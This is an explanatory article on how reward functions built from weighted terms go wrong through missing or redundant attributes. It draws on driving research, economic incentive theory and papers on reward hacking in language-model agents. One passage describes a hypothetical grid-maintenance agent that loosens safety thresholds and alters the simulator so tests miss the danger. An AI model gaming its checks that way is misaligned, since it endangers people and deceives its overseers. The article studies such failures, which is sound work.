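# Missing and redundant attributes in reward functions

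## How a reward function with several terms is built, and two ways it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, gradually favouring behaviour that earns a higher score. The *reward function* is the rule that computes the score. For most real tasks, the designer cares about several things at once, so the rule adds up several measurements. Two errors are common in choosing these measurements. The designer may leave out something that matters (a *missing attribute*), or include two measurements of the same thing (*redundant attributes*), so that it can count for more than intended. Many of the worked examples come from self-driving cars, and training language models raises the same two problems in a newer form.

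### From a drive to a single number

Suppose a car has to carry a passenger across a city. The program that drives it is the *agent*. At short intervals (usually a tenth of a second in driving simulators), the agent receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and picks an action, such as braking or turning the wheel. Its *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. A *trajectory* is one complete run, from the start of the trip until the car arrives or crashes.

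Every step of the trajectory earns a *reward*, a number that depends on the state, the action and the state that follows. The sum of the rewards over the whole run is the *return*. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write it as

G(τ) = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where τ is the trajectory and s and a are its states and actions. Traffic is partly a matter of luck, so one policy produces different trajectories on different days, and the learning algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest *expected* return, J(π) = E[G(τ)]. Most algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that they apply once for every step that has passed. Knox and colleagues leave the discount out when they judge a reward function. For a task with a definite end, they treat it as an aid to learning and no part of what the designer wants.

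The algorithm compares drives only by their return. If a fast, jerky drive has a higher return than a slow, smooth one, the algorithm will favour the fast, jerky one, even if the passenger would prefer the smooth one.

What the passenger thinks of it is an *outcome*: something that results from the agent's behaviour and matters to the designer. So is a minute of travel, or an injured pedestrian. A computer can't read most outcomes directly. It reads *attributes*, such as the seconds on a clock, a contact sensor, or the jerk of the car (the rate at which its acceleration changes). The designer multiplies each attribute x by a weight w to get a *term*, and adds the terms:

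R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes this weighted sum as still the typical form for driving. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) groups most of the terms under safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules.

Abouelazm and his co-authors also found that most of the publications they reviewed add the terms without explicit weights. They object that this gives safety the same weight as progress, but that is true only if all the terms are on the same scale, and usually they aren't. For example, Knox and colleagues print the full reward function of LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds. It is a sum of three terms: −0.1 for every time step, −0.1 for every step on which the car accelerates or brakes, and −1000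 × (v² + 0.5) for hitting something at a speed of v metres per second. The weights are built into the attributes, so a collision at walking pace, 1 metre per second, subtracts 1,500 points, as much as the time penalty for 25 minutes of driving.

Choosing the attributes is a separate step that comes before choosing the weights. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, begin with a list of objectives in ordinary words and ask why each one matters. "Drive safely" and "drive smoothly" become fewer collisions and less passenger discomfort, and "avoid tolls" becomes lower cost. They then look for measurable stand-ins, such as trip duration in seconds or trip cost in dollars. For collisions they suggest peak acceleration or jerk, but many driving papers penalise acceleration and jerk to keep the passenger comfortable. One attribute can therefore reflect two outcomes,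 and a reader can't tell from the list of terms alone how much each outcome counts.

### A table of terms and outcomes

A table does reveal it. Give each term a row and each outcome a column. In the cell where row k meets column j, write mₖⱼ, the amount by which attribute k rises when there is one more unit of outcome j (one more minute, one more collision) and nothing else changes. Then multiply each entry by the weight of its row and add down the column:

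Wⱼ = Σₖ wₖ × mₖⱼ

Wⱼ is the *total weight* of outcome j, the number of points by which one more unit of it moves the return.

Suppose a car's designer has written a reward function with four terms: the length of the trip in minutes, the minutes of delay beyond the fastest possible trip on that route, the number of collisions, and the number of accelerometer readings above some threshold.

| Term | Weight | Minute of travel | Collision | Jolt from harsh driving | Litre of fuel |
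|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip clock | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collision count | −1000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Accelerometer | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total weight** | | **−3** | **−1002** | **−2** | **0** |
| Weight the designer intended | | −1 | −1000 | −2 | −4 |

The fuel column is empty. Fuel is a missing attribute because the designer would give up four points to save a litre, but the return doesn't change when the car burns a litre.

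The travel-time column has two entries. The fastest possible trip is a constant for any given route, so every extra minute of travel is also an extra minute of delay. Each extra minute was supposed to subtract one point, but it subtracts three. For example, on a route that takes at least 15 minutes, one trip lasts 20 minutes and includes three jolts, while another lasts 23 minutes and includes none. Ignoring fuel, the intended weights give these trips scores of −26 and −23, which favors the smooth trip, but the actual reward function gives them −36 and −39, which favors the trip with jolts.

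The collision column has two entries as well, because a crash also trips the accelerometer. This is redundancy too, but it hardly matters, since the total is 1,002 points instead of the intended 1,000. Changing the weight on the collision count to −998 would correct the total without removing the overlap, and overlap does no harm when the total is what the designer wanted. For both fuel and travel time, the error is the difference between the last two rows of the table. A missing attribute leaves the total at zero when it should be something else, and harmful redundancy makes several entries add up to the wrong total, usually one that is too large.

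Only the ratios between the totals affect behaviour. As Shi and Knox point out, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every comparison between trajectories unchanged, so behaviour depends on the direction of the weight vector, not its length. Redundancy therefore distorts choices when some outcomes are counted more times than others, but a designer who somehow measured every outcome exactly twice would still have an agent that behaves as intended.

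A reward function can also include a term for an attribute but weight it so lightly that it has practically no effect, and checking the list of terms won't reveal this. The reward function published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, adds 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage. Knox and colleagues record the damage as a number between 0 and 1. On that scale, the most destructive crash possible subtracts only 0.00002 points, which 0.02 millimetres of progress cancels out. A crash also ends the run, so the agent loses the reward for any further progress, but that loss is practically the same for a scrape and a wreck.

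The table's main limitation is that it assumes the reward is linear in the attributes. LeTS-Drive's collision penalty grows with the square of the speed, so no single number fits in its collision cell, and the designer would have to split the column into collisions at different speeds. Sometimes no weighted sum is right. Knox and colleagues give the example of a designer who defines success as both arriving and not crashing, so doing well on one can't make up for failing at the other. Shi and Knox keep the linear form and rely on an older argument by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell that the attributes themselves can be nonlinear. This works, but it moves the difficulty from choosing the weights to filling in the table's cells.

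A reader can fill in every row of the table except the bottom one from the code, with some thought about what each sensor responds to. The bottom row holds the intended weights, which exist only in the designer's head, if they exist at all. The list of columns also exists only in the designer's head.

### Redundancy is a different thing from correlation

People who build country rankings face the same problem when they combine dozens of statistics into one index. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes the simplest case, in which two perfectly correlated indicators have weights w₁ and w₂, so the dimension they both measure has a total weight of w₁ + w₂. According to the handbook, a common response is to compute the correlations between indicators, then drop one of any closely correlated pair or reduce its weight.

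That response can go wrong when correlated indicators measure different things. In an index of how ready countries were for electronic business, the share of firms that used the internet and the share that had a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. These indicators may measure the same thing twice, or they may measure separate steps in adopting the technology, each of which deserves its own weight. The correlation alone isn't enough to tell which is true. The OECD recommends considering what each indicator measures and what the index is supposed to capture, alongside the statistics.

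The distinction between correlation and redundancy is even clearer for a reward function, because the agent's behavior changes the data. Fuel consumption and passenger discomfort are probably correlated in ordinary city driving, since hard acceleration increases both. But they are separate outcomes, because a long, gentle climb burns fuel without bothering the passenger, while a sudden swerve alarms the passenger and burns almost no fuel. If a designer saw the correlation and deleted the comfort term as redundant, the reward function would be missing an attribute. The agent could then learn to save fuel while steering abruptly, and the correlation would no longer hold. Redundancy depends on what the attributes measure rather than on which drives were recorded, so the trip clock and the delay term in the table above would stay redundant under any driving style.

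Two attributes can be redundant even if their measured correlation is low. For example, the collision count and the accelerometer both register crashes, but in a thousand recorded drives without a crash, the collision count is always zero, so its correlation with the accelerometer can't be computed.

### The survey of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues, who worked at Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, included missing and redundant attributes in a short list of checks for anyone who writes a reward function. Their article came out as a preprint in 2021 and in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. They tried the checks on 19 publications about reinforcement learning for driving. These were all the papers on the subject that they could find, when they began, from the top conferences and journals in robotics and machine learning, plus some from respected venues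 closer to the car industry. They picked 10 of the 19 for close study, arbitrarily by their own account, and wrote to the authors for details because only one of the 10 papers had fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run.

The eight checks look for these faults:

1. *Unsafe reward shaping*: extra reward that guides behaviour during learning instead of measuring outcomes, with no assurance that it leaves the best policy unchanged.
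2. *Mismatched preferences*: people agree that one trajectory is better than another, and the returns rank them the other way round.
3. *Undesired risk tolerance*: the returns make a gamble worth taking that people would refuse.
4. *Learnable loopholes*: trained agents show a pattern of bad behaviour, and the reward function encourages it.
5. *Missing attributes*: no part of the reward function measures some desired outcome.
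6. *Redundant attributes*: two or more attributes include measurements of the same outcome.
7. *Trial-and-error design*: the designer adjusts the reward function until the agents perform better, without examining what else the adjustment does.
8. *Incomplete description*: the publication omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor or the length of a time step.

A reward function that fails any of the first four has a problem, and one that fails any of the last four may have a problem and is worth investigating.

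The bottom row of the table shows why checks 5 and 6 belong with the warnings. None of the 10 reward functions in the article's appendix has a term for fuel. That is probably a mistake for a commercial taxi, but it may not matter in an experiment on crossing a single intersection, and nobody would expect a fuel term in the racing video game that one of the 10 comes from. Overlap between terms is just as ambiguous. Another of the 10 rewards the car for its speed and also subtracts 0.1 points per step to encourage a quick arrival, so both terms favour shorter trips. Whether their total is too high depends on how much the designers valued a minute, which the formula doesn't show.

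Knox and colleagues give figures for several of their other checks. They are confident that 13 of the 19 reward functions include shaping, and all eight author teams who explained how they arrived at their reward function had used trial and error. They don't count how many of the 19 papers have missing or redundant attributes. Section 4.5 of their article gives an example of each: a car that earns points for progress but none for the passenger's comfort, and a collision penalty that overlaps with a repair-cost penalty. Shi and Knox list redundant terms among the common pitfalls of reward design, but they cite this same article for it, and Knox is an author of both. Abouelazm and colleagues provide a partial count of omissions, naming nine publications that leave out comfort altogether.

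## What optimisation does to an outcome the reward leaves out

An omitted outcome has a total weight of zero, so it can get much worse without changing the return. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. They write that an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment".

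"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that the agent might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage. This follows from the weighted sum. If damage has even a small negative weight, enough damage will outweigh any given gain. If its weight is zero, no amount of damage lowers the reward, so the agent would break one vase or a hundred to save a tenth of a second.

Knox and colleagues describe a car that earns points for progress but none for comfort. It may learn to drive with high acceleration and jerk, even for a very small gain in reward. Suppose the car reaches 14 metres per second (about 50 kilometres per hour) by accelerating at 5 metres per second squared instead of a gentle 1.5. That saves about three seconds, and braking equally hard at the next light saves three more. If a minute of travel is worth one point, the six seconds saved are worth a tenth of a point, and the car gains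 them by driving in a way that throws its passenger back and forth.

### Harm requires competition

A reward function that assigns an outcome zero weight gives no direct incentive to increase or decrease it. How optimisation affects the outcome depends on how it is connected to the outcomes that do earn reward.

Optimising the reward may have no effect on an outcome it omits. The robot's reward also omits the picture on the wall, but no route across the room touches the picture, so it stays as it was. An omitted outcome may instead improve along with a rewarded one. A car that loses points for collisions will learn to crash less, and fewer crashes mean fewer traffic jams, even if no term in the reward measures jams. In both cases, the designer might never notice the omission.

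Comfort is different because it competes with travel time. Past a certain point, the car can only cover a given stretch of road faster by changing speed more sharply. If the reward gives comfort no weight, the car gets the highest return by sacrificing comfort wherever that saves time. This is the only one of these relations in which optimisation systematically damages the omitted outcome.

The relation between a rewarded outcome and an omitted one can change during training. Suppose a car is rewarded for short travel times but not for comfort. At first it swerves, and learning to hold its lane makes the ride both faster and smoother. Once it drives competently, it can only save more time by braking and accelerating harder, which makes the ride less comfortable. A designer who checked comfort only early in training would see it improving and miss the later decline.

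Amodei and colleagues argue that some harm can be expected even without competition, because people have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an accidental change is more likely to make things worse than better. This is plausible for an office or a city street, but much less so for an environment that nobody arranged or that is already in a bad state. The argument is also about averages, so a designer can't use it to predict which omitted outcome will suffer.

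### Paying teachers by test scores

Economists had studied the same problem in human workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may produce more at lower quality or wear out the machines.

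In their model, a teacher divides effort between a measured task (basic skills, t₁) and an unmeasured one (thinking skills, t₂). The effort has a personal cost C(t₁, t₂) for the teacher and a benefit B(t₁, t₂) for the school. The school chooses a rate of pay α for each unit of measured performance. If the measurement has no error, the best rate is

α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of a little more effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of further work on thinking skills rises as the teacher does more of it. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ has a simple meaning: it is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. The formula therefore pays for the benefit of more drilling minus the benefit of whatever the drilling pushes out. (With measurement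 error the rate also has to be lower, because the teacher dislikes pay that depends on luck.)

A made-up example shows how much the best rate depends on the ratio. Suppose a unit of basic skills is worth 10 and a unit of thinking skills is worth 12. If the tasks don't interact, the best rate is 10. If each unit of drilling displaces half a unit of the other work, the rate falls to 4. If it displaces nine-tenths of a unit, the rate falls to −0.8, and the school should pay teachers to drill less, even though drilling is useful. If the tasks support each other, so that each unit of drilling adds half a unit of the other work, the rate rises to 16. To decide how strongly to reward a measured outcome, a designer therefore has to know what it displaces.

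Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which it is best to pay no bonus. A homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The builder can shift effort freely between punctuality and these unmeasured qualities, and the job is worthless if the unmeasured qualities get no attention. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all the builder's attention to punctuality. With a fixed wage, the builder is willing to split the time as the homeowner prefers. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this explains why home remodelling contracts seldom include bonuses or penalties for timing, while commercial construction contracts often do, because commercial buyers can specify and check quality. They mention another possible explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design.

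Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, which is why the fixed wage works in their model. If an agent starts from random behaviour and every trajectory earns the same reward, the learning algorithm has nothing to learn from, and the agent's behaviour stays random. So a designer who can't measure courtesy can pay a builder a fixed wage, but giving a robot a constant reward won't work unless the robot has already learned to behave well elsewhere.

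### When optimisation runs to the end

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask what happens if an agent keeps improving an incomplete reward for as long as it can. They describe the state of the world by L numbers, s₁ to s_L, which they call attributes. The designer wants more of each attribute, so attributes are outcomes in the sense used so far, and the designer's utility function U(s) rises with every one. The agent's reward is a *proxy* that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L) and rises with each of those.

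A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a function that rises with every attribute. Once C(s) reaches 0, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value, bᵢ.

Their Theorem 1 is that if the optimisation settles at some final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute k were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, which doesn't depend on k. That would free resources to raise a measured attribute j. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy value, so the original state didn't maximise the proxy.

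The theorem depends on the agent freeing resources for j by lowering k. If k were the picture on the wall, lowering it would free nothing for j. If k were a by-product of j, the agent couldn't lower k while raising j. The theorem excludes both cases by assuming that each attribute can change independently and that all of them draw on the same limited resources. It shows what follows when outcomes compete for resources, but gives no evidence about how often they do.

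It isn't necessarily bad for an omitted outcome to fall to its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". Suppose each unit of revenue is worth 1 point and each unit of diversity 0.1 points, the two can't add up to more than 10 units, and neither can go below zero. The best state is 10 units of revenue and no diversity. Rewarding revenue alone leads to that same state, so leaving out diversity does no harm.

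Theorem 2 gives the condition under which omitting attributes is certain to be harmful. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is *compact*, which here means that it doesn't extend infinitely far in any direction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell put it loosely as the idea that a world pushed too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy ends with utility no higher than u, however low u is, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy for which this isn't guaranteed.

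The argument resembles the one for Theorem 1. Because the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact, one of them has the highest proxy value. Starting from that state, the agent can lower an omitted attribute a little more and use the freed resources to raise a measured one. The resulting state has a higher proxy value than any feasible state worth at least u. Any optimisation algorithm that reaches the highest feasible proxy value must therefore end in a state worth less than u.

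The condition can fail when the trade-off is a straight line. Suppose two attributes are worth 1 point per unit each and can't add up to more than 10. The states (10, 0) and (1000, −990) are both feasible and both worth 10 points, so the set of states worth 10 points is unbounded. An agent that maximises the first attribute will push the second to its minimum, but the designer still gets 10 points, however low that minimum is. Omitting the second attribute hurts the designer only if the trade gets worse as it continues. It usually does, because the tenth unit of most things is worth less than the first or is harder to obtain.

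Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. Moving resources to an attribute with higher sensitivity raises the designer's utility, and the reverse lowers it. The compactness condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows and some further technical conditions are met.

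### A recommender system with four attributes

The paper applies the model to a system that chooses which posts or videos to show people. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the model requires the squares of the four values to add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer puts revenue and engagement quality into the reward and leaves out diversity and well-being.

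Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start from a chronological or random ranking, where diversity and well-being are high, and plot utility rising and then falling. The numbers below illustrate the same equations but don't come from the paper. All values are non-negative, and the system starts with revenue and engagement quality at 2 and diversity and well-being at 6. In the table, the system raises the first two equally and, when it has to, lowers the last two equally.

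| State (revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 6, 6), the start | 4 | 16 |
| (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6), budget used up | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), the end | 14.14 | 14.1 |

At the start the squares add up to only 80, so revenue and engagement can grow without reducing the other two attributes. Once the budget is used up, every further gain requires a loss elsewhere. The first exchanges still increase the designer's utility, because sensitivity here is 1/(2s) and a unit of budget therefore adds more utility at 3.74 than at 6. The system passes through the best possible state, (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility is 20. Nothing in the reward distinguishes this state from the others on the way up, so the optimisation continues.

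The trade-off is most lopsided at the end of the path. Between (7, 7, 1, 1) and the final state, the system gives up all the remaining diversity and well-being to raise the proxy by 1 per cent, from 14 to 14.14. Amodei and colleagues warned about this kind of tiny advantage. It appears here because the last units of an omitted attribute are valuable to the designer but free up very little budget.

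How bad the result looks also depends on the starting point and how many attributes the reward omits. If the system had started at (1, 1, 1, 1), with a utility of 4, optimising the same incomplete reward would have raised utility to 14.1, and the designer would probably have called it a success. With J of the four attributes in the reward, the final utility is 10√J, which is 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. A reward that includes three of the four attributes therefore still raises utility above the original 16.

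That might seem to conflict with Theorem 2, according to which even one omission can be arbitrarily costly. The difference is the floor. Diversity and well-being can't go below zero in this example, so the loss stops there. For a real outcome, the floor is a question of fact. A passenger can only get so uncomfortable before the car reaches its physical limits, but injuries to pedestrians can get much worse than the level at which the designer would have stopped the project. The example is a model of a recommender, with a constraint that no one measured on any platform, so it can't tell how far a real one would travel along this curve. (The paper also proves that utility can rise if the agent leaves omitted attributes alone or people keep revising the proxy, each under extra assumptions.)

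### An agent that keeps some regard for what nobody measures

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an omitted attribute has no influence on the agent. That is realistic for a car that learns only from its reward. But a language model has usually learned a lot from human text and earlier training before anyone applies a particular reward, so it may still do some things well that the reward doesn't measure.

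Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, include this in a model adapted from Holmstrom and Milgrom. The quality of an agent's work has N dimensions, and the evaluation covers K of them. The agent divides limited effort among all N, with diminishing returns on each. The designer would weight dimension i by wᵢ, and the evaluation weights it by rᵢ. The alignment gap, λ, is the share of the agent's behaviour that the evaluation drives. The rest comes from goals the agent has already absorbed from the designer.

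From these they compute a *distortion index*, the weight that actually guides the agent divided by the weight the designer intended:

Dᵢ = λ × rᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ) for a dimension that the evaluation covers

Dᵢ = 1 − λ for a dimension that it omits

When λ is 1, the index is the actual weight divided by the intended weight. For the car in the earlier table of terms and outcomes, the index would be 0 for fuel, 3 for travel time and 1 for jolts.

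Wang and Huang prove that an omitted dimension gets less effort than the designer would give it. Omitted dimensions have the lowest index, so if one gained effort, every dimension with a higher index would have to gain effort too, and the total would exceed the budget. The proof is sound, but it assumes that each dimension needs its own effort, so that all of them compete. This assumption about production isn't on their list of axioms. They acknowledge that effort on a covered dimension can also improve an omitted one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both accurate and coherent. They say this weakens the effect without eliminating it, as long as some omitted dimension is imperfectly correlated with all the covered ones, but they don't prove it.

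The recommender gives a sense of how much λ matters. If quality is the square root of effort and the budget is 100 units, Wang and Huang's model has exactly the same constraint as the recommender's sum of squares. Give all four attributes an intended weight of 1, and let the evaluation cover the first two with that same weight. At λ = 1 the final utility is 14.1, as before. At λ = 0.9 it is 15.5, and at λ = 0.5 it is 19.0 out of a possible 20. An agent that retains half of the intended regard for diversity and well-being loses only 5 per cent of the achievable utility, even though the reward omits both. (These figures come from combining the two models, and neither paper contains them.)

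A designer can use Wang and Huang's index to compare dimensions but can't treat 1 as a dividing line, because only the ratios between weights matter. Wang and Huang claim that a covered dimension gets too much effort when its index is above 1 and too little when it is below 1. If the evaluation in the same recommender, with λ = 0.5, weights revenue and engagement at 0.9 instead of 1, both have an index of 0.95 and should get too little effort. Yet each gets about 39 units, where the ideal is 25, because the omitted attributes have an index of only 0.5 and the effort they lose goes to revenue and engagement.

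The index has a more basic limitation when attributes are missing. Wang and Huang suggest computing it before deployment, and the first step is to list the task's quality dimensions. A designer who forgot about fuel when writing the reward may well forget it again when writing the list.

### Do more tools mean more omissions?

Wang and Huang discuss agents that use tools, such as a language model with access to a web browser, a calendar and a payment system. They argue that as an agent gets more tools, the share of quality that its evaluation covers falls towards zero, and that the severity of the resulting misbehaviour grows without bound.

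The argument starts from their fifth axiom. With T tools, the number of quality dimensions is at least

N = T + α × T(T − 1)/2

Each tool adds one dimension, because the agent can use it well or badly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, because the agent can pass the output of one to the other well or badly. The constant α is the fraction of pairs that interact. Each dimension costs some minimum amount to evaluate, so if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, T, the share of dimensions covered, K/N, has to shrink. If one pair in five interacts and the designers can afford five checks per tool, 10 tools give 19 dimensions and 50 checks, and 100 tools give 1,090 dimensions and 500 checks. With 1,000 tools, there are about 101,000 dimensions and 5,000 checks, enough to cover about 5 per cent of the dimensions.

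The fall in coverage follows from the axiom by simple arithmetic, so the axiom deserves more scrutiny than the proof. Wang and Huang justify it by observing that in software engineering, the number of communication channels between modules grows with the square of the number of modules. They argue that α can't be zero, because combining tools that never interact would be pointless. But α could shrink as the toolkit grows. If each new tool interacts with at most five existing ones, N never exceeds 6T, and a budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools can cover everything. Large toolkits probably look more like this, with clusters of related tools and few links between clusters, but this is a guess, and Wang and Huang have no data on it either.

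They also count dimensions without weighting them by importance. Five per cent coverage is alarming if all 101,000 dimensions matter equally, but much less so if the 5,000 checks cover the interactions that involve payments and deleted files. They concede that N depends on how an analyst divides up "quality", and reply that their results hold for any division in which K is smaller than N. That reply is enough for the result about under-investment, but not for a claim about the ratio K/N, which changes whenever the analyst divides quality differently.

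One overall score for the whole task could in principle cover all the interactions at once. Wang and Huang answer that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, so K = 1, but this confuses the number of scores with the number of outcomes that affect a score. The designer's objective in their own model is a single number, the weighted sum of all N qualities, and an evaluator that computed it correctly would cause no distortion. Wang and Huang are right that it is hard to build a score that responds correctly to everything. But a single check on the final result, such as whether the right person received the right amount of money, can cover many interactions.

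Wang and Huang infer that distortion must become more severe as coverage falls, but the under-investment result they cite establishes only that there is some loss. Their equations allow the loss to shrink as coverage falls. The table below gives the utility the agent achieves as a percentage of the best possible, assuming equal weights, square-root returns to effort and an evaluation that correctly weights everything it covers. These figures are again calculated here from the model and do not appear in the paper.

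| Share of dimensions covered | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.9% | 77.4% | 70.7% |
| 10% | 96.5% | 57.5% | 31.6% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 77.3% | 10.0% |

The result is as bad as Wang and Huang suggest if λ = 1, but for any smaller λ the loss eventually disappears as coverage approaches zero. An evaluation covering almost nothing leaves almost every dimension with the same index, 1 − λ, so the agent weighs nearly everything in the right proportions, guided by what it had already absorbed. Their conclusion holds only if λ is 1 or moves towards 1 as tools accumulate. Long training on a narrow evaluation could conceivably push λ towards 1, but the model treats it as fixed.

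Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work, but they make a testable prediction. If the same base model is given more tools, the qualities that nobody evaluates should get worse.

### Complete lists can also fail

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a reviewer named Neth criticised Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell for considering only proxies that leave out some attributes, when a proxy might instead respond to every attribute in an oversimplified way. Cross and colleagues find conditions under which a proxy that depends on every attribute can still be catastrophic, meaning that unlimited optimisation drives human value to its lowest possible level.

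A railway junction with two switches gives a small example of how an almost correct objective can fail. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the setting that makes two trains collide, 0. The agent's values match on the first three settings, but it values the collision at 1, so optimisation leads it to choose the collision. Results like this show that a catastrophic objective could pass a designer's checks, but not how likely training is to produce one. Forgetting an attribute, by contrast, is an ordinary mistake that doesn't depend on an unlucky training outcome.

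Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider reward errors of every kind, including omissions. In one hypothetical example, an agent maintains the software for a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, and outages decrease. The reward omits the damage that the shutdowns were preventing, and preventing that damage conflicts directly with reducing outages. The agent also changes the simulator, so the tests don't reveal the danger.

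A designer could fix this reward after seeing the failure. Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance, and they prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed objective that is safe for a highly capable agent must contain an enormous amount of information about what people want. Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A reward built from attributes rests on nearly the opposite assumption, because a single weight for fuel determines how fuel affects the value of every trip. They also prove a version in which outcomes form groups of equal value, but knowing one group's value still gives no information about another's. The theorem therefore doesn't measure how much harm comes from leaving one term out of an otherwise good list.

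Their other main result applies more directly to the recommender. Even with very little information about what people want, there is an objective that improves on doing nothing useful if the agent optimises it only to a limited degree. The recommender's reward omits half of what the designer cares about, but the designer would still have been better off if the system had stopped anywhere between (2, 2, 6, 6) and (7, 7, 1, 1).

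## How designers find a missing attribute

The designer of the recommender knew that the reward left out diversity and well-being, but most designers don't know what their reward leaves out, because nothing in the code indicates an omission. Designers can look for a missing attribute in four ways: asking whom the agent affects, comparing the returns of chosen trajectories, adding up each term over a whole run, and watching trained agents.

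### Listing outcomes by stakeholder

The simplest check starts with a list of everyone the agent's behaviour affects. For a self-driving car, Knox and colleagues name passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, nearby pedestrians, cyclists and residents, and society at large. The designer can ask what events on a drive could leave each of them better or worse off, and then check whether the reward function has a term that measures each event.

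Knox and colleagues list eight attributes that a driving reward may need. The table compares them with the reward function that *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) used to train a car in its simulator.

| Attribute | Some of the people it matters to | Nearest term in the CARLA reward |
|---|---|---|
| Progress to the destination | Passenger | Distance towards the goal |
| Time spent driving | Passenger, taxi company | Change in speed |
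| Collisions | Everyone on the road | Change in collision damage |
| Obeying the law | Regulator, other road users | Change in overlap with the sidewalk and with the opposite lane |
| Fuel consumption | Owner | None |
| Vehicle wear | Owner | None |
| Passenger experience | Passenger | None |
| Effects outside the car | Residents, road authority, society | None, apart from collisions |

A blank in the last column may be deliberate, so the designer has to decide whether it is a mistake. Dosovitskiy and colleagues allowed all the cars in their experiments to ignore speed limits and traffic lights, so they left both out of the reward on purpose. Leaving them out of a taxi's reward would be a serious mistake. Which attributes belong also depends on the place and the owner, which is why Knox and colleagues suggest that an ideal design might need many reward functions.

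Existing performance measures can't adequately replace the list. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how far the cars travel between disengagements, when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. People also calculate miles per collision and miles per fatality. Knox and colleagues point out that each of these measures covers only two of the eight attributes, distance and one kind of bad event.

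The eight headings are broad, so a designer can fill one in and still miss an attribute that belongs under it. Knox and colleagues describe the fear of a passenger whose driver brakes later than the passenger would like. For a moment, the passenger can't tell whether the driver has seen the danger. The drive may be safe, and an accelerometer registers nothing because the car hasn't started to brake. A designer who put an accelerometer term under "passenger experience" would consider that heading filled, but the term would miss this fear.

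An inventory can only contain outcomes that somebody thought of. It also relies on each term's name. The table lists "change in speed" beside travel time because the two sound related, but that doesn't show that the term measures travel time.

### Comparing pairs of trajectories

It is hard to say how many points a drive deserves, but often easy to say which of two drives is better. Knox and colleagues' check for mismatched preferences relies on this. If people agree that trajectory A is worse than trajectory B, the returns should agree too:

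A is worse than B ⟺ G(A) < G(B)

The designer chooses two trajectories where most people agree which is better, then calculates both returns from the reward function, without any training. A single pair ranked in the wrong order proves that the reward function is flawed, but not how seriously.

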